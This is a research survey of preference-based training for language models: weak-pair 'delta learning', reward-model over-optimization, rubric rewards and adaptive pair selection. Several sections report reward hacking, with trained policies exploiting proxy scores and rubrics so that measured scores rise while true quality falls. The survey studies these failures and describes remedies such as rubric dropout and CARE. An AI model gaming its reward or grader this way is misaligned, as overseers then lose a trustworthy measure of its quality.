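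In their simplest experiment, the researchers defined an answer's quality as its number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, averaged 5.9 such sections per answer. The researchers trained copies of it on answers with a known number of sections.

| Training | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Sections produced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
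| Imitation | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| Preference | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| Preference | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| Preference | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two increased the number of sections in its own answers from 5.9 to 81.1, although no answer in the training data had more than three. Controls that reversed the preference or compared answers with equal numbers of sections show that the direction of the preference caused the increase.

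The trained model extrapolated the preference for more sections until it had turned nearly every word into a heading. The data show only that three sections are better than two, which is consistent with a reward that rises forever and with one that peaks at four and then falls. Because all the labels agree, the data also don't limit how far training can push the model. If readers like a few headings but dislike dozens, a developer could learn this only from comparisons that include answers with too many.

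### An 8B model trained on smaller models' answers

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters that had learned from worked examples but not yet from preferences. The developers of Tülu 3 had built a preference dataset from the answers of much stronger models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from two small models of the same family and always labeled the larger model's answer as better. The table gives average scores on 11 standard tests.

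| Preference data | Average score of the preferred model | Score of the 8B model after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | Stronger models | 63.0 |

The pairs from Qwen's 3B and 1.5B models worked as well as the original dataset. The 3B model, which supplied the preferred answers, had about the same average score as the 8B model before training, but the two were good at different things. On a set of hard math problems, the 3B model scored 63.1 and the 8B model scored 31.2. Training raised the 8B model's score to 42.6, still far below the 3B model's. More than two thirds of the total gain came from this test and two others, on chat and truthfulness, and the 8B model had started behind the 3B model on all three.

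Instruction following is a better example of a model going beyond its training data. The 8B model's score rose from 71.3 to 78.6, while the 3B model scored 64.0. On school math problems, training on the pairs from Llama raised the 8B model's score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the preferred Llama model scored 75.7.

In the most tightly controlled experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3B model, so no preferred answer could be better than what it already produced. Its average on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas imitating its own answers lowered the average to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. This is good evidence that a model can learn from the difference between answers, but the gain was small.

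Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between preferred and rejected answers grew, up to about 0.55 points, and then leveled off. Once the preferred answers were as good as those of the model in training, raising their quality further made little difference.

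Two pairings made the 8B model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 14B or the 32B model. During this training, the 8B model became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answers. The researchers suggest that when both answers are much better than what the model can produce, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behavior, but the reason for the failures remains uncertain. Training on pairs in which the preferred answer is better therefore does not always improve the model.

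Labeling the larger model's output as better can also be a mistake. Qwen's 3B model was easier to trick into giving unsafe answers than its 1.5B model. After the 8B model was trained on that pair, its average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that it learned to be less safe because the larger Qwen model was the less safe one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to 82.0, after training on the Llama pair, whose larger model was harder to trick.

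### The theorem for two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues proved that learning from two weak teachers can work in a simple setting. Each input x is a random vector with d independent, normally distributed entries. Its correct label is 1 if its dot product with a fixed vector θ* is positive, and 0 otherwise. A student and two teachers label inputs by the same rule, but each uses its own vector in place of θ*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*. Accuracy is 80% at 36 degrees and 50%, the same as guessing, at 90 degrees.

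Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. These changes cancel when the teachers agree and move the student toward the stronger teacher when they disagree. On average, the student's vector moves in the direction of the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.

Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with θ*. The theorem requires

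κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀(e₀ · e_Δ) > 0

Here e₀ is the part of the student's scaled vector perpendicular to θ*, and it represents the student's mistakes. The vector e_Δ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches the truth. The second term measures how much the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing mistakes. If κ is positive, d is large enough and training is the right length, the student improves with high probability, even if it started better than both teachers.

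Geng and colleagues give an example with a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are 0.81 for the student and 0.59 and 0.31 for the teachers, so the useful signal is (0.59 − 0.31) × 0.35, or about 0.096. If the teachers' mistakes are random, they will be almost perpendicular to the student's in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs meet the condition.

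Real teachers' mistakes are not random. Suppose this student's only error is giving weight to polish, which should not count. If both teachers give polish the same weight, it cancels out of their difference and does no harm. But if the stronger teacher's scaled weight on polish is more than about 0.2 above the weaker teacher's, κ becomes negative and training initially makes the student worse. A larger language model may well write more polished answers as well as more correct ones.

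The theorem guarantees an improvement of order κ², which can be tiny. In the 80% example, with unlimited data and teachers whose mistakes are exactly perpendicular to each other and to the student's, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student's vector ends up pointing along the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below that of either teacher. The theorem explains how a student can surpass its teachers, but not gains as large as those of the 8B model. It also requires training to stop in time, and the teachers' labels alone aren't enough to determine when to stop.

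### Later tests on reasoning and style

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on models that write out their reasoning. They trained an 8B model on pairs of solutions to math problems, always preferring a 7B model's solution to a 3B model's without checking either answer. This helped about as much as training on pairs of solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with correct solutions preferred to incorrect ones. Training the 8B model to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

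They then kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones and took the preferred solutions from increasingly strong models. Math scores changed little, but science and programming scores kept rising, even though all the training problems were in math.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained an 8B model on pairs of solutions from a single model, varying whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. The 8B model's average score on math tests rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. They conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from this kind of training whichever solution is preferred, although reversed pairs lowered scores in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

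Combining weak signals from several pairs of models can improve a stronger model more than using any single pair. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of adjustments to Qwen3-8B on each of several pairs of smaller models that all performed worse than it, then merged the adjustments. Qwen3-8B's average score rose by 6.8 points on reasoning tests with three pairs and by 7.3 points on search tasks with four, which was 2.1 and 4.3 points more than with the best single pair. Mixing the datasets instead did worse than using the best single pair.

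A more critical test came in October 2026. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller model in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, can identify the preferred one with accuracy

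1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller model in 30%. Choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then identifies the larger model's answer 75% of the time. More answers from the same two models won't reduce that accuracy. The shortcut can also be missing from the overall figures. If the larger model uses bullet points more often in math but less often in code, the difference may average to zero, even though bullet points remain a good clue to which model wrote the answer within each subject.

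Curci and colleagues replaced the answers in a preference dataset, which had been built from many models' answers and a model judge, with answers from fixed pairs of models. Training on the original data raised a 1B model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a fixed pair than with the original data. Using more models to generate the answers recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested, even without a judge.

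These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair can match a dataset built with a strong judge. The two studies trained different models and mostly used different pairs, and neither isolates the cause of the conflict. Developers already use the approach. According to Curci and colleagues, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 found that pairs labeled by model size and pairs labeled by a judge each contributed something the other lacked.

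### Who made the comparisons, and what the systems surpassed

Most of these experiments ranked outputs by their true score, the amount of noise or the size of a model, without anyone judging them. These rules are inexpensive to apply and avoid people's biases, but they require knowing in advance what makes outputs better on average. Model size was a good guide for the Qwen pair, matching GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time, but a poor guide to safety. The experiments therefore test whether a system can extrapolate from correct or mostly correct comparisons, but give much less information about whether people would supply them.

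The exception is T-REX with the crowdworkers' rankings, which beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. But in four of those five, the constant reward for survival also beat the best demonstration. In the fifth, Seaquest, T-REX scored 655 and the best demonstration scored 600. If the approach carries over to human labels, it would make the judges' task easier, because they could compare outputs at a level they understand.

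Beating the outputs in the training pairs is also much easier than beating the best human work. The T-REX demonstrations were deliberately weak. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, the demonstrations from an earlier study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues were 38 times better on average.

| Game | Best T-REX demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,188 | 3,336 | 19,844 |
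| Breakout | 33 | 221 | 79 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 |

T-REX beat its own best demonstration in six of these seven games but beat the stronger demonstration only in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues' method started from the stronger demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons, and it beat the best demonstration in only three of nine games. This would be expected if improvement gets harder as demonstrations get better, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

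The language-model experiments have the same limitation. Training raised the 8B model's score on school math problems to 83.4%, but people already knew the answers to those problems. Geng and colleagues suggest that training on preferences between human-level outputs might let models exceed human ability, but they leave this to future work.

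## Whether excellent outputs must themselves be compared

The weak-pair experiments suggest that a developer can improve a model without comparing any excellent outputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to the opposite view in *Chasing the Tail*. They argue that a reward model must above all be accurate among the best outputs, and should therefore learn from excellent ones. They start from over-optimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

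### How over-optimization develops

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

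The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let a and b be fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The gain in the first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

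Random errors in the proxy explain part of this, because choosing the highest score partly selects for errors that happen to raise it. Quality then improves less than the score suggests, but ordinary random noise would not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to features, such as length, that stop predicting quality outside the training data.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the achievable gain grows like

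√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. In their model, outputs share no features. An output that nobody has compared is therefore average as far as anyone can tell, and a policy can gain only by choosing among the compared outputs. Under this assumption, the answer to the section's question is plainly yes.

In the experiments, a 70B reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The best gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted nearly as well. By the square-root formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. But the researchers measured these gains on answers to prompts that had not appeared in any comparison. The reward models could still pick out good answers, so they must have used features that these answers shared with the compared ones. The theory's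 strict conclusion therefore does not carry over to reward models that generalize.

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is also a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will remain as a policy is trained against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from a separate 32B judge. The rating of a policy trained with one reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with a judge that had received no special training. The cause is uncertain because the two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, and a follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

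### Why errors among the best outputs matter most

Zhang and colleagues ask which errors in a reward model make the trained policy worse. They assume that training reaches the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, and that policy weights each output by e^(r/β). They measure true reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly over it. An output with a reward of 0.9 is then better than 90% of the reference policy's outputs, and a policy's expected reward equals its win rate against the reference policy.

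They also assume that the proxy score depends only on true reward, through some function f, and that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 as well. The proxy may put outputs in the wrong order, but it does not change how many receive each score. Theorem 1 states that the KL divergence then depends only on β, whatever the errors, and that the trained policy's expected true reward is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

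Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the outputs that the proxy scores u. The exponential gives high scores far more weight than low ones. With β at 0.1, the share of the weight on the top tenth of scores is

(e¹⁰ − e⁹) / (e¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.63

The next tenth has 23%, and the whole bottom half has 0.7%.

The table gives win rates, computed from the theorem, for reward models that reverse the order of some outputs and rank the rest correctly. A β of 0.1 moves the policy about as far from the reference as keeping the best of nine outputs does, and a β of 0.02 about as far as keeping the best of 49.

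| Penalty β | No errors | Best tenth reversed | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed | All but the best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 80.3% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% | 89.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 52.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |

Reversing the ranking of the best half of outputs produces over-optimization, with the win rate falling as the penalty gets lighter, while reversing the worst half hardly matters. A reward model that ranks only the best tenth correctly does poorly under a heavy penalty but almost perfectly under a light one. Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern in their own curves and find that ranking the best 40% correctly is nearly enough at every level of optimization.

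Reversing the ranking of only the best tenth of outputs lowers the score by at most ten points, because even the output that the reward model wrongly ranks first is better than 90% of the reference policy's outputs. This loss is small if the developer wants to beat the reference policy, but serious if the goal is to beat the best demonstration. If that demonstration is better than 95% of the reference policy's outputs, training with a light penalty would lead to outputs worse than the demonstration.

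### What the theorem leaves open

The exponential weights outputs by score rather than quality, so a bad output with a high score does as much damage as a misranked excellent one. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of outputs and ranks everything else correctly. With β at 0.02, those outputs would make up 39% of what the trained policy produces, and its win rate would fall from 98% to about 60%. Comparing excellent outputs with one another would never expose this error, because people would have to see the bad outputs that score well.

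The assumption that score depends only on quality is also strong. It rules out a reward model that gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score, which is a common error. The theorem does not cover such cases, though it may still describe them roughly.

The theorem establishes where a reward model must be accurate, but not which comparisons will make it accurate there. In the two-feature example, comparing the poor outputs (1,0) and (0,1) helped the reward model rank the new output correctly against the best demonstration. To conclude that people must compare excellent outputs, we must also assume that what the reward model learns from worse outputs doesn't carry over to excellent ones.

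A further objection is that real training takes a limited number of steps and may never reach the best policy in the theorem. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. An output's influence on each step is proportional to its current probability. They prove that two reward functions lead to nearly the same policy if they differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start of training. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

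This makes errors on rare outputs less dangerous, but it also makes correct scores on them less useful. If an excellent output is very rare at the start, a short training run will hardly raise its probability even when the reward model recognizes it. Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. The policy can get stuck for a long time on a fairly probable output of middling quality, so scoring that output too low can speed up progress toward better ones. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

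### Excellent outputs from stronger systems

When a developer draws pairs at random from the reference policy, only 1% contain two outputs from its best tenth. A quarter contain two outputs from its worse half, which has less than 1% of the weight when β is 0.1. Outputs better than a strong demonstration may be rarer still. A stronger system is therefore the obvious source of excellent outputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been post-trained, with Bradley-Terry reward models fitted to different sets of pairs. GPT-4.1 supplied all the preferences and judged the results by comparing the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model. They also measured scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

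| Source of the pairs | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Replacing the model's own outputs with better ones from a stronger model made the results worse. Using both doubled the number of pairs, but it raised only the win rate and not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stronger model's answers led the reward model to learn superficial features that a language-model judge rates highly.

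Both answers in each borrowed pair came from Gemini, so the reward model can't simply have learned to recognize Gemini's style. Borrowed pairs alone more likely gave poor results because two Gemini answers seldom differ in the ways that a weaker model's answers do. If neither answer contains a basic medical error, comparing them can't teach the reward model how heavily to penalize such an error. This explanation fits the rule for identifying contrasts, but the experiment did not test it. A larger dataset might also solve the problem, since Zhang and colleagues used only about 5,000 pairs from each source and note that others have succeeded with millions.

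### Rubrics refined on good and great pairs

Zhang and colleagues use the excellent answers to write a rubric for each prompt. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric can ignore style because it rewards only what its criteria mention.

GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers then showed it two answers and asked it to revise the rubric to tell them apart. In one case, both answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes and tied under the original rubric. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion for saying that the patient needs an urgent scan, and only one answer met it.

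"Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For "great and diverse" pairs, the researchers collected answers from 16 leading models. When they used several pairs, they repeatedly scored the candidates, took the top two and revised the rubric. The table gives win rates against Qwen3-8B after training, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Basis of the rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | HealthBench score |
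|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

One great pair beat one good pair in every column, which is the clearest evidence that comparing better outputs helps. The gain from four pairs is harder to interpret because no condition used four good pairs, so some of the gain may come from revising the rubric more often. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with four diverse pairs declined much later.

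The researchers also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, which represented the high-reward region. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the original rubrics to 42.2% with one good pair, 45.8% with one great pair and 49.2% with four. Ties counted as errors, so figures below 50% do not mean the rubrics did worse than chance. Agreement on weaker answers changed much less, from 66.2% to between 66.7% and 69.8%. This fits the theory, although the diverse pairs produced better policies despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers (47.9%).

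GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, defined which answer was better and judged the final policies. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that disagreement between judges would not obscure the effect of the pairs. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captured GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. HealthBench provides a partly independent check. None of the policies won more than half of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B, and the excellent answers already existed, so the experiment does not show that the method can make a system better than the best available examples.

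### How policies exploit rubrics

Studies from 2026 show that rubrics can also be over-optimized. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and graded it on HealthBench's hardest questions with both the inexpensive judge used in training and a stronger one. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%.

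Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the policy can't rely on any single criterion. Leaving out about half of each rubric raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

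A better judge does not solve the problem, because the rubric may be incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on medical questions with a judge that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

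Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. They found a milder imbalance of the same kind in HealthBench, so some of the improvement in Zhang and colleagues' HealthBench scores may reflect more complete answers rather than better ones. This objection applies less to the win rates, because GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons without a rubric.

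*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubrics during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition that reduces the reward to zero when violated. Otherwise, the judge adds or sharpens a criterion that separates the two answers. Of the methods tested, this was the only one whose win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers kept rising over 300 steps.

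CARE examines whatever currently scores highest, good or bad, so it addresses the error that comparisons among excellent outputs alone would miss. But it needs a reliable reference answer. A developer trying to surpass every existing answer can still use the best one as the reference, and Li and colleagues allow the policy's answer to be better than the reference. The judge must then recognize an improvement without having an example of it.

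### Reconciling these results with weak pairs

Geng and colleagues improved an 8B model as much with pairs from two small models as with a dataset built from much stronger ones. There are several ways to reconcile this result with the claim that reward models need excellent examples, which it seems to contradict.

The first possibility is that weak pairs suffice when the reward model has the right form, as in the two-feature example, and fail when the relation between features and quality changes among the best outputs. The mathematics supports this account, and so do failures such as the model that turned nearly every word into a heading and the feeding robot that overshot the mouth. But no one has shown that the right form caused the successes. Another conjecture is that the weak pairs taught general habits, such as careful reasoning, that are useful at every level of quality.

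The length of training is another explanation, and it has better evidence. In the table of reversed rankings, misranking the best tenth loses only 0.4 points with β at 0.2 but 6.1 points with β at 0.02. Gao and colleagues' curves, the longer rubric runs and Yang and colleagues' experiment all show improvement before decline. Geng and colleagues' theorem also requires training to stop at the right time. An imperfect reward can therefore help a model that moves a short way from its starting point, even if it would fail over a longer distance. There is no measurement of how far the 8B model moved or whether its scores would have fallen with more training. The model with too many headings shows that weak pairs can push a policy much too far in an ordinary training run.

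The training method is less likely to explain the difference. Geng and colleagues used DPO and a similar method, SimPO, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained policies on explicit rewards. But DPO can also lead to over-optimization. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, its implicit reward also departs from what people want when the policy moves far from the reference. Raychev and colleagues saw quality decline with a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. Explicit reward models can also succeed with weak examples, as T-REX did in several Atari games. DPO on a fixed dataset may be safer because it does not search for new outputs with high scores, but testing this would require training policies with both methods on the same weak pairs and comparing the results at equal KL divergence.

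The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because "excellent" and "weak" depend on the model being trained. The small model that supplied Geng and colleagues' preferred answers was much better at hard math problems than the 8B model, so on that subject the weak pairs contained answers that were excellent by the 8B model's standards. Results were poorer when the preferred answers came from a model well below the 8B model's level. In both studies, some pairs from much stronger models made results worse. Both studies are consistent with the advice to compare outputs at or somewhat above the current level of the model being trained, although neither varied the outputs' level while holding the difference in quality within each pair constant.

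If that is right, the useful comparisons change as the policy improves. Gao and colleagues estimate what fresh labels would add if a developer retrained the reward model k times at equal distances. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the final gain would rise by b d log k, because each new reward model must be accurate over only a short distance. They assume, without testing it, that the constants stay the same in every round, and the survey reports that the benefit shrinks with repetition.

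## Choosing pairs adaptively

Most of the designs so far fix each pair's share of the comparisons in advance. A developer can often do better by labeling a small batch, refitting the reward model and using it to choose the next batch. This helps because the best design depends on weights that the developer can learn only from the answers, and because each round of training produces new outputs to compare.

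### Why earlier answers matter

Suppose the developer in the two-feature example has already collected 1,000 comparisons of adjacent demonstrations. From these, the developer can estimate the sum of the two weights as 1.25, with a standard error of 0.08, but can learn nothing about their difference (the weight on correctness minus the weight on polish). The target contrast between (4,1) and (3,3) is again −0.5 times the sum plus 1.5 times the difference, so the next labels should go to pairs that measure the difference.

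The best of those pairs depends on the difference being measured. Under the true weights, the difference is 0.75, and comparing (3,0) with (0,3) gives 3.6 times as much information per label as comparing (1,0) with (0,1). If polish were worth nothing, the difference would be 1.25, and comparing (2,0) with (0,2) would be more informative than either of those comparisons. Fifty labels comparing (1,0) with (0,1) would measure the difference with a standard error of about 0.3, which is accurate enough to choose a reasonable pair for the remaining labels.

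Tournament organizers face a similar problem. *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) proposed scheduling the pairings expected to give the most information about the players, then recalculating once the results are in.

### The loop and the batch

Adaptive methods for language models mostly repeat the same four steps:

1. Generate several outputs for each of a sample of prompts.
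2. Use the current reward model to score the possible pairs by a selection rule.
3. Have people or another model label the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels collected so far. Some methods also retrain the policy that generates the outputs.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma et al., 2025) generates new outputs in every round because a fixed set of answers does not improve as the policy does. If people kept comparing the original answers, the policy could not learn from better ones.

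Refitting after every label would be slow, so developers choose pairs in batches. Simply taking the highest-scoring pairs could fill a batch with near-copies of the same comparison. Lin and colleagues avoid this with a matrix V that adds up x xᵀ over the pairs already chosen, where x is the difference between two outputs in how their rewards respond to each parameter. They pick the pair with the largest

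√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

and update V before picking the next one. The update needs no label. For example, if V starts as the identity matrix, the pair (1,0) and (0,1) has a score of 1.41. Once the developer has picked it, a second copy has a score of only 0.82, while adjacent demonstrations still have a score of 1.41.

Smaller batches let the developer react to new labels sooner. When Shen and colleagues varied the batch size from 125 to 1,000 labels, their D-optimal rules did better with small batches, but the other rules showed no clear trend. Their reward model was a small network on top of fixed features, and retraining it took only a few minutes. Frequent retraining takes more compute when it updates the whole language model.

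### What each rule selects

A rule is useful here if it selects pairs that inform the target contrast. To test the rules, suppose people can compare any two of five outputs: the three demonstrations plus (1, 0) and (0, 1). The earlier comparisons have determined the sum of the weights, and the developer considers the true weights (1, 0.25) and the rival weights (0.25, 1) equally likely.

Ensemble disagreement is the simplest rule. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels and selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues chose video clips this way in 2017 and found that it made results worse in some tasks.

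Another rule is to choose the pair with the most information gain, the mutual information described earlier. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses this rule to choose a small set of candidate reward functions to show a human designer, who picks the best one.

D-optimal selection applies the D criterion to the last layer of a network. Shen and colleagues choose the batch that maximizes

det(Σ p̂(1 − p̂) x xᵀ)

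where x is the difference between the two outputs' last-layer activations and p̂ is the current model's prediction. A second version adds the information from earlier labels to the sum. This matters in the example. If the developer could choose only adjacent demonstrations and the weak pair, the first version would split every batch equally between them, so half the labels would go to a sum that is already well known. The second version would give the whole batch to the weak pair.

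Several other rules come from dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins and tries to find the best. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use an ensemble to give each output an upper and a lower plausible reward. The highest plausible chance that A beats B is then

p_high(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(upper(A) − lower(B)))

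and the lowest, p_low, uses the lower reward for A and the upper one for B. They compare several rules built on these bounds:

- InfoMax selects the pair with the widest range between p_low and p_high.
- MaxMinLCB first selects the output with the best worst case against its rivals. It then applies optimism to the rivals, selecting the one that could plausibly do best against the first output.
- DeltaUCB selects the pair with the highest p_high, which is the pair with the largest plausible quality gap.

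The table shows what each rule selects in the example and how much information one label then gives about the weight difference, under the true weights.

| Rule | Pair selected | Information about the weight difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | (1,0) with (0,1) | 0.22 |
| Information gain | (1,0) with (0,1) | 0.22 |
| D-optimal, counting earlier labels | (1,0) with (0,1) | 0.22 |
| InfoMax | (1,0) with (0,1) | 0.22 |
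| MaxMinLCB | (3,3) with (2,2) | 0 |
| DeltaUCB | (3,3) with (1,0) or (0,1) | About 0.01 |
| Random selection | Any of the ten pairs | 0.04 on average |

Random selection does better than both MaxMinLCB and DeltaUCB. MaxMinLCB looks for the best output in the pool, which is already known to be (3,3). DeltaUCB finds a pair with a large gap, but the answer is predictable and mostly reflects the known sum of the weights.

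The first four rules succeed partly because the weight difference is the only large unknown left. If the reward depended on ten other unknown features that didn't affect the target contrast, these rules would use labels to learn them too. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first finding, among the policies that could plausibly be best, the two whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain. The method then selects the question that gives the most information about that difference.

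In one of their illustrations, a robot can collect food along two promising routes. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of the four it would take to learn the value of every item. In the two-feature example, the best policy under the true weights produces (4,1), and the best policy under the rival weights produces (3,3). The difference between those policies is exactly the target contrast, so this rule best matches the developer's aim, provided (4,1) is already on the list of possible outputs.

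### D-optimal selection in practice

In each round of Shen and colleagues' experiment, eight selection rules chose from 22,500 pairs, made from ten answers to each of 500 random prompts. Reward models, not people, supplied the labels. D-optimal selection's lead, described earlier, held whether or not the rule took previous labels into account.

The researchers also used the rules to choose pairs of answers to different prompts, from a random sample of 20,000 such pairs. With every rule, this usually gave better reward models for the same number of labels.

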